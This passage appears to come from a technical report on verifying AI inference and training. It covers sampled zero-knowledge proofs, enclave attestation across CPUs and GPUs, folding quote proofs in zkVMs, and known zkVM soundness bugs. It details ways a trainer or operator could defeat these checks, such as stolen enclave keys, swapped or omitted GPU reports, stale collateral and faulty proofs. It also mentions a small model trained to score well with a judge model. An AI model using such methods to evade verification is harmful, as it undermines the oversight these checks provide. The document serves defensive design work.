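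This doesn't fit the paper's own formula. If 1% of answers need a 1,200-second proof, proving adds 12 seconds to the average. A system that proves 1% of its answers cannot be more than 100 times as fast, on average, as one that proves them all. Most users would never wait for a proof, so 0.8 seconds may fairly describe their experience, but someone still has to generate the proofs for the other 1% of answers.

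The claims fit better if the contract proves only one answer from each selected batch. With 100 answers in a batch, it would prove one answer in 10,000. The table takes 0.8 seconds and $0.07 as the figures without proofs, and uses Chan and colleagues' estimate of $45 to check a proof on the blockchain:

| | 1% of answers proved | 0.01% of answers proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 12.8 s | 0.92 s |
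| Speed-up over proving everything | 94 × | 1,304 × |
| Average cost per query | $0.52 | $0.07 |
| Chance of catching one false answer | 1% | 0.01% |

The advertised speed and price therefore belong with a much lower chance of detection than 1%.

The 99% throughput figure seems to be the share of answers that need no proof. Chan and colleagues assume the enclave slows the GPU by 15 to 20%, which would limit throughput to about 87% before any proving.

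The simulation took its enclave speeds from NVIDIA's published benchmarks. Its main experiment tested a rival method, in which a small model judges the quality of each answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to score well with the judge got 0.89, almost the same as the honest 70-billion-parameter model's 0.91. Their human ratings were much further apart, at 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger. This is good evidence against relying on such a judge. But the experiment did not include an operator with a stolen enclave key, the problem the random proofs are meant to solve.

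Proofs of inference have also become much faster. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU in August 2026. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 19 seconds. Attestable has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't check its soundness. But if proofs stay this fast, proving every important answer may be simpler than proving only a sample.

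### How large must the penalty be?

By the deterrence condition given earlier, the penalty must exceed (1 − P)/P times the gain, where P is the probability of detection. If each answer has a 1% chance of being proved, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain:

0.99 / 0.01 = 99

If the contract selects 1% of batches and proves one of the 100 answers in each, P falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The penalty must then be more than 9,999 times the gain:

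0.9999 / 0.0001 = 9,999

An operator who falsifies more answers in the batch is more likely to be caught but also gains more. Suppose they falsify m of the 100 answers and gain g from each. The chance of detection is m/10,000 and the total gain is mg, so the penalty must exceed

(10,000 − m) × g

Whether the operator falsifies one answer or all 100, the penalty has to be about 10,000 times the gain from a single answer.

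The penalty may still be affordable when the operator gains little by cheating. Running the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one saves $0.0008 on a 1,000-token answer, so a penalty of $8 is enough. But if a false answer triggers a trade that earns the operator $1,000, the penalty has to be nearly $10 million.

Chan and colleagues suggest adjusting the proof rate to the stakes, with no proof for a one-cent query and a proof every time for a $1,000 trade. Virani turns this into a rule that scores each query by the money at stake, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of its data, and uses the score to choose between an enclave, a dispute period and a proof. But if the proof rate for low-value queries is zero, someone with a stolen key can falsify a million answers and save $800 with no risk that the random draw will select one for a proof.

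### Who can check an encrypted query?

Active watchers would make the required penalty much smaller. If they recomputed half of all answers, a penalty about equal to the gain would be enough. Chan and colleagues argue that a single honest watcher brings the chance of detection close to 100%.

But a watcher can't recompute an answer without the query, and the operator publishes only the query's hash. The user could reveal the query to someone who has the weights and enough GPUs, but few people would pay for a second run to check an answer that cost a tenth of a cent. If the weights are secret, only the operator and the model's owner can recompute the answer. A second enclave could do so privately, but a flaw that broke the first enclave might break the second too.

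Checking an enclave's result is much easier on Base, where anyone can recompute it from public data and collect the operator's deposit by proving it wrong. When queries are private, nobody may be able to make that challenge, so the random proofs may be the only protection against a broken enclave.

### What would change for training?

To use this arrangement for training, the trainer would run the job on GPUs with enclaves, which would sign a record of each step. The resulting model would be provisional, because the verifier would have only the enclaves' signatures as evidence of how the trainer made it. Once the trainer had committed to the whole transcript, a random draw would pick the steps to prove. Until those proofs had been checked, the verifier could allow safety tests but should not allow the trainer to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them if a proof later fails.

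A bad training step does more damage than a false answer because it corrupts every later checkpoint, while a false answer doesn't affect later answers. As with replay, the later steps can all pass their checks if the trainer computed them correctly from the corrupted checkpoint.

The trainer also stands to gain much more than a fraction of a cent. If passing off the false model is worth $1 million and takes only one bad step, and the trainer has to prove 1% of steps, the penalty must exceed $99 million to deter cheating.

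The verifier could draw steps during the run instead, as long as the trainer commits to each one first. A failed proof would then stop the run early and save computing time, but the verifier would be no more likely to catch a single bad step.

### The price of proving a sampled step

*VeriLoRA* (2025) proves a single step of LoRA fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues ran its code on an 80 GB A100 GPU with inputs of 2,048 tokens. Proving one step took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Checking each proof took another 40 to 47 seconds.

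For the smaller model, the proof took about 11,100 times as long as the step, far worse than the thousandfold ratio that Xia and colleagues quote from earlier work. At that rate, proving 1% of the steps would take 111 times as long as the training. To keep proving time below 10% of training time, the trainer could prove only about one step in 111,000.

It may be more practical to fix the number of proofs. A hundred proofs for the smaller model would take about seven hours on one GPU, however long the run was. A 10,000-step run would take less than four minutes at the speed in this test, and the hundred proofs would cover 1% of its steps. That sample would expose widespread cheating but probably miss a single bad step.

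Proving full pretraining would take far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it takes 500,000 times as much as the training itself, so proving even a 1% sample would take 5,000 times as much. Their own proposal for proving sampled steps uses a different method and doesn't need enclaves.

The trainer must also be able to recover the state before any step that might be drawn. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one copy of the weights takes about 810 GB, so the trainer would probably save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps in between, as in AFTUNE.

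### The closest training systems

No published system appears to combine training in an enclave with occasional succinct proofs. Xia and colleagues list the more general idea of committing to training steps first and proving a random sample later as an open problem. They ask how low the overhead of continual commitments can be, and what the trainer should store rather than recompute.

Akgül and colleagues use both tools for fine-tuning, but their system proves every step. An optional enclave controls access to the data and enforces the declared settings, while the proofs cover the arithmetic. This division makes sense, but it doesn't save any proving time.

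OVIG, by Su and colleagues, is the closest match in how it accepts results. It accepts a trained model by default, then audits random intervals and takes the trainer's deposit if any fails. A committee replays the intervals, so the verifier must trust a majority of its members instead of an enclave or a proof system. The checks add 14.3% to the computation.

Su and colleagues also account for honest trainers who fail an audit by mistake. Let e be the probability of that, V the private value of getting away with cheating, S the computing cost saved by cheating, and R the payment for the job. The penalty L must satisfy

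L > ( S + (1 − P) × V ) / (P − e) − R

They set e at 0.5%. If P is 1% and the trainer cheats only to plant a backdoor, so that S is zero, the penalty must exceed 198V − R, compared with 99V − R if honest work were never punished by mistake. If P is no higher than e, the formula no longer applies, because cheating is no more likely to be punished than honest work.

With random proofs too, an honest operator could fail because of a crash or a rounding mismatch, even though a proof system should accept every correct proof. If even one honest answer in 10,000 failed this way, a 0.01% chance of detection would not deter cheating.

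### What the proofs insure against

With an enclave alone, someone who steals the signing key can lie indefinitely and go undetected. Random proofs limit this. If each answer has a 1% chance of being proved, the first failed proof comes, on average, at the 100th false answer. If the chance is 0.01%, it comes at the 10,000th. Everyone else also learns from the failure that the hardware may be broken.

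This protection is useful in a market for cheap answers, where a cheater has to lie many times to make much money, but weak for a training run, where one bad step may be enough. In both cases, the verifier relies less on the chip manufacturer and more on the proof system, the random draw and the deposit.

The proofs also don't protect secrecy. A broken enclave could leak every query and all of the weights while still giving correct answers, and every proof would pass.

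## Joining CPU and GPU attestations from different vendors

A trainer who wants enclaves to sign every step of a run has to protect the GPUs as well as the CPU, and these usually come from different companies. NVIDIA's GPUs can't form an enclave on their own, so they extend one that an Intel or AMD CPU has already set up around a virtual machine (VM). The verifier therefore receives several pieces of evidence, signed with keys that different companies certify, and has to decide whether they describe one protected computer. This is called composite attestation.

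### The evidence from one server

A server might run an Intel TDX virtual machine (AMD's SEV-SNP plays the same role as TDX) with eight NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the virtual machine returns it in a TDX quote, which also contains the measurement of the machine's software.

The VM then asks each GPU for a signed report. NVIDIA publishes few details of this process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting the traffic between an H100 GPU and its driver. Each GPU has a secret key that NVIDIA burns in during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. Checking the report takes four steps:

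1. Follow five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and ask NVIDIA's servers whether it has revoked any of them.
2. Check the report's signature and nonce.
3. Read the driver and firmware versions from the report, and download NVIDIA's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions.
4. Compare the report's 64 measurements with the lists.

These measurements cover the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the training program. The VM sends the program to the GPU, so only the CPU's quote contains evidence about it. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

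### Two appraisal services and one verdict

The verifier can make these checks itself or use the vendors' online services. Intel's service checks the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, which returns a signed token. Intel's service then embeds that token in its own. In the terms of an IETF draft, Intel's service is the lead verifier. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service issues no token.

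Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for joint CPU and GPU verdicts, for use on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a token with a verdict for each component, an overall verdict, and a true, false or unknown value for whether the components are provably bound to one another. Under the draft, a customer releases secrets, such as the key to a dataset, only if every component passes and all of them are bound.

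A verifier shouldn't rely on the overall verdict alone. The draft's sample token marks the Intel platform "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories against it, yet both the platform's own verdict and the overall one are "affirming". The sample is illustrative, but a lenient policy could produce the same result in practice. A verifier that wants to reject unpatched machines has to read the details or set the policy itself.

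### Genuine reports from different machines

Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A runs the approved VM but has an unprotected GPU, and server B has a genuine GPU in confidential mode. The operator passes the verifier's nonce to the VM in A and the GPU in B. Both return fresh reports with valid signatures. If nothing in the VM checks which GPU it is using, the training can run on the unprotected GPU in A, where the operator can read or change it.

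Sending the same nonce to every device rules out old reports but not this swap. Putting a session key in the quote doesn't prevent the swap either. Umbra's attestation service, for example, hashes the nonce together with key material from the client's encrypted connection and puts the result in the quote's message field. This stops the operator from presenting one VM's quote over a connection to another, but the quote still doesn't identify the GPUs.

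The VM's own software can make the missing link:

1. The NVIDIA driver in the VM and the GPU agree on secret keys using SPDM, a standard protocol for identifying devices and encrypting traffic to them. The GPU has to authenticate this exchange with a key that NVIDIA has certified. Otherwise, a fake GPU could carry out the exchange and pass the nonce to a genuine GPU for signing.
2. The VM checks the GPU's report and refuses to send work to a GPU that fails.
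3. The VM puts a hash of the reports in its own quote:

message = SHA-512( nonce, VM's public key, GPU report 1, …, GPU report 8 )

The 64-byte hash exactly fills the message field. A verifier who has read the VM's software and knows that it follows these steps can conclude that the VM checked these eight GPUs and sends work only to them. In the example, the unprotected GPU in A can't complete the exchange. If the operator redirects the traffic to the GPU in B, a genuine GPU does the work.

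The GPU could still be in another building, with the operator relaying encrypted traffic to it. The operator can't read or change that traffic, so the GPU's location hardly matters for a claim about how the trainer made a model. It does matter to a verifier who wants to count the chips at a site or who relies on guards to keep attackers away from them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation provides no evidence of where a machine is.

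This method also depends entirely on the VM. Someone who has broken the CPU's enclave can forge a quote that includes genuine reports from GPUs the VM never used.

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes having a "lead attester" join the attestations. This could be the security component that measures a server's firmware. The lead attester signs the nonce, its own measurements and a hash of each device's evidence. Each device also signs the same nonce, so someone who steals the lead attester's key can't forge the devices' reports. But they can present reports from different servers as coming from one server.

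The software that gathers the evidence could also leave a device out. If a server has eight GPUs and the software submits reports from seven, the lead attester's signature will still be valid. The verifier can detect the omission only by comparing the reports with a separate list of what the server should contain. Without this check, a trainer could hide the eighth GPU and use it for undeclared training.

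### Keeping the device as the VM found it

The host can still change a GPU's settings after a one-time check. TDISP, part of the PCI Express standard for connecting devices to processors, makes the device lock its settings before the VM accepts the device.

*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) describes additional evidence, an interface report from the device. The device issues this report only in the locked or running state, when its firmware prevents the host from changing the interface. The report can list details such as the memory ranges through which the VM controls the device. Once the VM accepts the device, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted link.

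The lock works only if the device's firmware behaves correctly. The verifier can check the firmware's hash, but most of NVIDIA's code for confidential mode is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily look for mistakes in it. The draft also doesn't cover moving a running VM to another server, so a trainer who moves one would need to attest the new combination from scratch.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

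Without TDISP, a GPU cannot access the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data out and decrypts it, and results come back the same way.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver for NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 encrypts the content of commands to the GPU's control processor but not all of the bookkeeping around them. A malicious host could change the pointers that mark positions in the command queue and so repeat, reorder or skip commands. They consider this a partial threat to the integrity of the computation. They couldn't fully examine the path that launches the training computations because that software is closed-source.

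Asad and Grunseid found that their Blackwell B200 server still used bounce buffers in mid-2026 because the hardware and driver support for TDISP wasn't yet available for it. Linux had gained initial support for encrypting the PCI Express link only in February 2026. Ge and colleagues describe bounce buffers as a drawback of Hopper and contrast Hopper with the newer Blackwell generation.

Blackwell's main improvement so far is in the connections between GPUs. GPUs training a model together constantly exchange activations and gradients over NVIDIA's NVLink. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode lets one VM use eight GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted, so someone who taps the links could read or alter the gradients. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Hopper also leaves GPU memory unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts both NVLink and GPU memory.

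Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. That assumption holds when eight GPUs run separate jobs, but not when they train one model together. A joint verdict on such a run would also need to cover the NVLink connections, which the current format does not.

NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them, including NVLink. As of June, NVIDIA's engineers were still working on how to attest so many parts as one system. In a talk that month, Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components to prevent relays and substitutions among the open problems.

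### The cost of protected training

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of unprotected performance. Asad and Grunseid measured similar figures for running finished models on a well-configured server, but training on eight B200s slowed down more:

| Model and number format | Unprotected | Protected | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
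| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10 to 18% and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, but it did not slow the GPUs' arithmetic.

These results are for a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, where the slowdown could be much larger. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly, so data going to another server has to pass through both servers' processors and bounce buffers. Copying data from the processor to a GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection.

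### Attesting a thousand servers

A cluster of 1,000 such servers produces 1,000 CPU quotes and 8,000 GPU reports, and the GPU reports contain 512,000 measurements. Checking the signatures and hashes isn't much work for a computer. The verifier also needs:

- the vendors' lists of correct hashes, revocation records and patch levels at the time of the check
- a list of the servers and GPUs that should be in the cluster
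- evidence that the servers exchange training data only with other attested servers.

*C8s* (2026) describes a way to organise this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters. Each server sends a combined CPU and GPU report to a central service, which checks both parts. The servers then communicate over encrypted connections tied to their attestations. If the central service ran in an enclave, an outside verifier could check only the service's quote and rely on the service to check the servers. A bug in the service could then let in a fake server, so the trainer should keep the original evidence for the verifier to recheck.

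One fake server can do a lot of damage. In the most common way of training on many servers, they average their gradients at every step, so false gradients from one server affect the whole model. If each server had an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 was compromised would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

### Recording who took part

Large runs rarely keep the same servers throughout, because machines fail and the trainer replaces them. Kostal and colleagues' format assumes that the CPU and GPUs in a VM stay the same, and requires full re-attestation after any change. The verdict also describes the machine only at the moment it produced the evidence. The draft's sample token is valid for eight hours, so a 30-day run would need 90 consecutive tokens for each server.

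None of these drafts covers training runs, but a trainer could add the joint verdicts to the hash chain described earlier. Each time the membership changes or the servers renew their attestations, a new period e begins, and the trainer commits to a membership record:

Mₑ = H( e, first step, servers' public keys, all evidence, policy, joint verdict )

The record of every training step then includes Mₑ alongside the usual commitments.

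Suppose a server fails at step 5,000 and the trainer restarts from the checkpoint saved at step 4,900. The replacement server goes through attestation, and M₂ takes effect from step 4,900. The transcript keeps the 100 discarded steps and marks them as abandoned, so the trainer can't secretly rerun part of the training until it gets a result it likes. The other servers then refuse connections from any machine not listed in M₂. Otherwise, the trainer could use an unattested server for a few steps and leave it out of the record.

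The membership record should commit to the original evidence as well as the verdict. A verifier who later learns of a flaw in a firmware version can then identify which servers ran it and at which steps.

### More protection and more companies to trust

With only a CPU enclave, the verifier has to trust the GPUs' operator or have the enclave recheck the GPUs' work, as GOAT does. Joint attestation avoids both by bringing the whole computation under hardware protection. But the verifier then has to trust NVIDIA's chips, firmware, driver and signing keys as well as Intel's or AMD's. A verifier who uses the online appraisal services also has to trust the companies running them. If TDISP later gives network cards direct access to protected memory, the verifier will have to trust the cards' makers too.

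The CPU and GPU do different jobs, and neither checks the other's work. Someone with a stolen NVIDIA key could impersonate a GPU, read the weights and return false gradients, which the CPU would not detect because it does not redo the arithmetic. Someone who controls the VM could send the GPU the wrong program, and the GPU would run it correctly. As with nested checks, a false claim can pass if either the CPU or the GPU check fails. An attacker would have to defeat both only if chips from rival makers each did the whole job.

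NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs in the Vera Rubin rack. This leaves fewer companies to trust, but a flaw in NVIDIA's designs or theft of its keys could affect both kinds of chip.

Outsiders can also do little to inspect any of these chips. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that this is the biggest obstacle to using enclaves to verify AI agreements. A certificate can show that NVIDIA made a GPU, but it can't reassure a government that suspects NVIDIA of building in a backdoor.

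## Checking enclave quotes inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine

A trainer with a thousand attested servers may not want to show every quote to everyone who asks about a model. The certificates in a quote identify the individual machine, and the version numbers in the quote reveal how well the trainer keeps that machine patched. The trainer could instead check the quotes inside a zkVM and publish a short proof that they all passed. This is the nested arrangement described earlier, so it can hide and compress the evidence but doesn't make quotes harder to forge.

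Blockchain companies wrote most of the software for checking enclave quotes inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, mainly to reduce fees. It handles Intel's SGX and TDX quotes, which follow a scheme called DCAP (Data Center Attestation Primitives). Automata's *DCAP* explains that the scheme lets anyone check a quote against data Intel publishes, without contacting Intel each time.

### Six checks on an Intel quote

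The verifier first downloads the collateral, which consists of Intel's certificates, revocation lists and patch-level tables. The checks then go like this:

1. Check the quote's signature, which covers the measurement and the message field.
2. Check the quoting enclave. A key specific to the processor signs a report on this enclave, and the report contains a hash of the key that signed the quote. The verifier also compares the enclave's identity with the one Intel publishes.
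3. Follow the processor's certificate through an intermediate certificate to Intel's root certificate.
4. Look up the certificates in Intel's revocation lists.
5. Find the machine in the patch-level table for its processor family. Each row gives a minimum version for every component, and the verifier takes the highest row whose minimums the machine meets. One neglected component is therefore enough to make the whole machine out of date.
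6. Read the resulting status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate", and any security advisories.

The verifier still has to decide which statuses to accept and whether the measurement belongs to the program they expected.

### What the proof makes public

To move these checks into a zkVM, a developer compiles an ordinary checking program to run in it. The prover supplies the quote, the collateral and a time. The zkVM runs the program and produces a proof that this program, identified by its hash, gave a particular output. The verifier sees only the output and the proof.

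datachainlab's *zkDCAP*, which runs on a zkVM called RISC Zero, outputs:

- the enclave's measurement and message
- the status and security advisories
- the processor family
- a hash of the root certificate
- the version number of the patch-level data
- the dates between which all the collateral is valid.

The verifier has to compare the root hash with Intel's. Otherwise, a prover could create its own root certificate, sign a complete set of false evidence with it, and produce a valid proof that everything matched.

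A zkVM has no trustworthy clock, so a dishonest prover could supply a date from before a patch came out. To prevent this, datachainlab's program outputs the period when all the collateral is valid, and a smart contract checks that the blockchain's time falls within it. If the patch-level table is valid from 1 to 31 March and a revocation list from 10 March to 9 April, the contract accepts the proof only between 10 and 31 March.

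Valid collateral can still be outdated. Suppose Intel publishes a new table on 15 March that marks a platform as out of date, but the old table doesn't expire until 31 March. A prover could keep using the old table for another 16 days. To prevent this, the contract also rejects any table whose version number is below the latest one it has recorded. Intel's "standard" option can return tables up to about 12 months old to give operators time to patch. Automata's contract uses the standard option unless the caller asks for another, so a verifier of training runs should choose one explicitly.

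Intel signs the collateral, so whoever supplies it can't invent a favourable table, but they can supply an old one or stop updating it. Automata keeps copies on blockchains, and its *DCAP Services* offers automatic updates to prevent silent failures. datachainlab's design needs at least one operator to keep fetching Intel's latest data.

### Proving time and cost

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Checking a quote directly on the blockchain takes 4 to 5 million gas, according to Automata, while checking a proof takes less than a tenth of that. *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* reports that an early attester from Phala, a company that runs enclave servers, needed eight hours to produce one proof. reliqlabs' *zkDCAP*, a separate project with the same name as datachainlab's, takes about seven minutes.

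| Implementation | zkVM | Proving time | Gas to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phala | RISC Zero | 8 hours on a 64-core processor | about 250,000 |
| Automata | RISC Zero | 2–5 minutes, remote service | 351,000 |
| Automata, Groth16 proof | SP1, version 3 | under 2 minutes, remote service | 325,000 |
| Automata, Plonk proof | SP1, version 3 | under 2 minutes, remote service | 410,000 |
| reliqlabs | SP1, version 6 | 7 minutes on 24 virtual processors | not reported |

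Groth16 and Plonk are proof formats that take little computation to check. A Groth16 proof from reliqlabs is 352 bytes. Phala's and reliqlabs' figures are undated, and Automata's SP1 figures come from a version now three major releases old. An April 2025 copy of Automata's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, lists slightly lower costs of 4 million gas for a direct check and 300,000 with RISC Zero. datachainlab doesn't publish times or costs. Because the hardware differs, it is hard to say how much of the improvement since Phala's attester comes from better software.

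Automata supports a third zkVM, Pico. Automata's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP* presents this as a way to diversify, but the contract's documentation lists Pico as available only for local testing. Supporting several zkVMs adds protection only if the verifier requires proofs from more than one.

reliqlabs' default program proves only part of the check. An ordinary computer under the prover's control validates the certificate chains, and the zkVM proves the remaining seven of ten steps. The proof therefore shows that the quote passes if the certificates were valid, and the verifier has to check those separately or trust the prover. The project also includes a program that proves all ten steps.

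SP1's GPU prover doesn't work on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, because that mode disables a memory feature the prover needs. A trainer whose GPUs all run in this mode would have to generate the proofs on CPUs, as reliqlabs does, or send the job elsewhere. A remote proving service can normally read the quotes, so it is unsuitable if the trainer wants to keep them private.

*Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lu and Sun) describes a TikTok project that writes the checks directly as equations instead of using a zkVM. The project aims to remove the need to trust a cloud company's attestation service. But a consortium may have to audit the equations and generate the proof keys, so users would have to trust the consortium instead.

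### Folding 720,000 quotes into one proof

Suppose 1,000 servers each produce a quote every hour for 30 days:

1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 quotes

Separate proofs would take 234 billion gas to check at 325,000 gas each, Automata's figure for SP1 with Groth16. Recursion can reduce them to one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a zkVM can check two proofs and produce a single proof that both were valid. Automata has worked on combining SGX quotes with RISC Zero, but none of these projects has published a folded training run. One could work like this:

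1. Every hour, each server puts a hash in its quote's message field. The hash covers a fresh public random number, the server's public key and the latest link in the transcript's hash chain.
2. The trainer proves that all 1,000 quotes passed the six checks and contain the right message. The same proof covers the hashing of every training record since the previous hour's link.
3. A second program takes the proofs for two neighbouring periods, checks both, and confirms that one period ends at the link where the next begins.
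4. The trainer repeats this until one proof is left.

If a, b and c are links in the hash chain and m and n are numbers of quotes, each join follows the rule

(a → b, m quotes) and (b → c, n quotes) give (a → c, m + n quotes)

Combining the 720 hourly proofs takes 719 joins, which fit in a tree with ten levels. The final proof would cover all 720,000 quotes, from the first link to the last. It could be as small as a proof for one quote, whereas the quotes themselves could take up 5.9 GB if each reached the 8,192-byte limit that zkVerify's *TEE Verifier* sets.

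At seven minutes per quote, keeping up with 1,000 quotes an hour would take about 117 machines of the kind reliqlabs used, or roughly three virtual processors for every server in the cluster. The actual number should be lower because the conversion to Groth16 has to happen only once, at the end. The servers also share most of their collateral, and a server's certificates usually stay the same from hour to hour, so a program that stored the results of earlier checks would need to check only one new signature on most quotes. The joins would add some work, but nobody seems to have measured the total.

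A verifier who doesn't use a blockchain may not need a zero-knowledge proof that the quotes were checked. If each quote takes ten signature checks and a processor core does 10,000 a second, one core can check all 720,000 quotes in 12 minutes. For a regulator, the proof's main benefit is that the trainer can keep the quotes secret.

### What the trainer can hide

A proof can conceal the servers' certificates, exact patch levels and number. Succinct, the company behind SP1, already makes similar proofs for photographs, which show that a valid Apple-attested key signed a picture without revealing the attestation. The trainer would need a proof that is zero-knowledge as well as succinct. They would also need a modified checking program, because datachainlab's and Automata's programs both output the processor family and the full body of the quote.

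Once the certificates are secret, the verifier can't count the machines, so a trainer could run 1,000 virtual machines on a few attested servers and present them as a cluster of 1,000 servers. The program in step 2 has to confirm that the quotes come from 1,000 different machines and that those machines match a membership list the trainer committed to earlier. Even then, the verifier couldn't tell whether another trainer had counted the same machines in a different run.

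By day 31 of the run, the collateral from the first day has probably expired, so a contract that compares it with the current date would reject the folded proof. The program should instead compare the collateral with the time of each quote. The public random number shows that the trainer made the quote no earlier than a certain time, and publishing a hash of each hour's quotes soon afterwards shows that they existed by then.

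The trainer should keep the originals in case a quote's status changes later. These programs check only Intel's part of the evidence, so the proof covers the GPUs only if the attested software has checked their reports.

### Assumptions in the Jovay audit

OpenZeppelin (2025) published an audit of the quote checks for Jovay, a blockchain from Ant Digital, on 16 October 2025. Jovay checked quotes directly with Automata's contracts and planned to add zero-knowledge proofs later, but most of the audit's assumptions would also apply to a proof.

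The audit depends most on Jovay's owner, who maintains the list of approved measurements. Someone who steals the owner's key can approve malicious software, and genuine enclaves running it will then pass every check. The audit also assumes that the enclave's source code is public, so outsiders can compile it and confirm the measurement. A training attestation also needs a list of approved measurements and public source code, because a proof that a server ran an approved program is only as reliable as the process for approving programs.

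Jovay saves gas by caching keys that have already passed the full check, much as the folding program could cache certificates. The audit assumes that the owner promptly removes these keys when Intel withdraws approval from a platform. Until the owner removes them, the shortcut accepts quotes that a full check would reject.

OpenZeppelin found 22 issues, none of critical or high severity, and Jovay resolved them all. In one, the contract could treat missing collateral as valid if the caller supplied a time of zero. Jovay had also patched a critical bug in Automata's check of expiry dates. A zkVM would produce a valid proof of the result of either faulty check.

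### Soundness bugs in zkVMs

Even a flawless zkVM proves only that a quote passed verification, and a forged quote can pass. In 2025, researchers forged a TDX quote that passed Automata's on-chain check on a test network, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The zkVMs themselves have also had serious bugs. A zkVM turns each instruction into equations that the prover's values must satisfy. If an equation is missing, the prover can choose a value that should have been fixed, and could perhaps make a failed signature check look like a pass. L2BEAT, which tracks the risks of blockchain systems, lists two such bugs in RISC Zero in 2025, and SP1 had two soundness bugs in 2026:

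| Fix announced | Affected zkVM | Problem | Fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | RISC Zero | missing equation for instructions using three registers | 2.1.0 |
| August 2025 | RISC Zero | missing equation for signed division | 2.2.0 |
| April 2026 | SP1 6.0.0–6.0.2 | recursion accepted invalid proofs | 6.1.0 |
| October 2026 | SP1 6.0.0–6.8.0 | verifying software could accept invalid proofs | 6.8.1 |

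LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two flaws in an earlier version of SP1 that together let a prover generate false proofs. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct fixed them before any funds were at risk.

The April 2026 bug matters most for the folded training run because it was in the part of SP1 that combines proofs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32612* (2026) explains that SP1 used one set of table sizes when the prover committed to the tables and another when evaluating them, but never checked that the two sets matched. A prover could therefore fold in a proof that would fail if the verifier checked it directly. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that the October bug affected people who checked certain proofs with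 SP1's ordinary software. They might well have included a regulator who avoided the blockchain.

A zkVM's developers can disable a faulty version. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* reports that an emergency stop shut down the on-chain verifiers affected by the June 2025 bug. Automata's contract rejects proofs from zkVM versions that the developers have frozen.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the code, has covered only parts of these systems. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined a project that verified the equations for 62 instructions but assumed that the links between SP1's components, its memory and some of its lookup tables were correct. SP1 also failed a standard test of one verified jump instruction, because the instruction's equations leave out a step that sets the last bit of the target address to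 zero. The verification missed this because the theorem's assumptions excluded the inputs that trigger the bug. The bug makes some valid programs impossible to prove but doesn't appear to allow false proofs.

The checking program can also contain bugs. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor found a flaw in a library for programs that run on another zkVM, OpenVM. The flaw let a prover fake one kind of cryptographic check even though OpenVM's proof system was working correctly. Phala had to modify a standard cryptography library to run its checks in RISC Zero, and a mistake in that kind of code could produce a valid proof for an invalid quote.

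### The mathematics behind the proofs

Most zkVMs begin with proofs based on hash functions. The prover uses a Reed–Solomon code to expand a record of the computation into a longer table, then commits to that table. The verifier checks a few random positions. Security depends on how likely each check is to expose a false table.

Suppose the expanded table is four times as long as the original and the verifier examines 64 positions. Developers have often relied on a conjecture that each position misses a false table with probability of only about 1/4. Mathematicians have proved a weaker bound of about 1/2:

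(1/4)⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹²⁸, but (1/2)⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁶⁴

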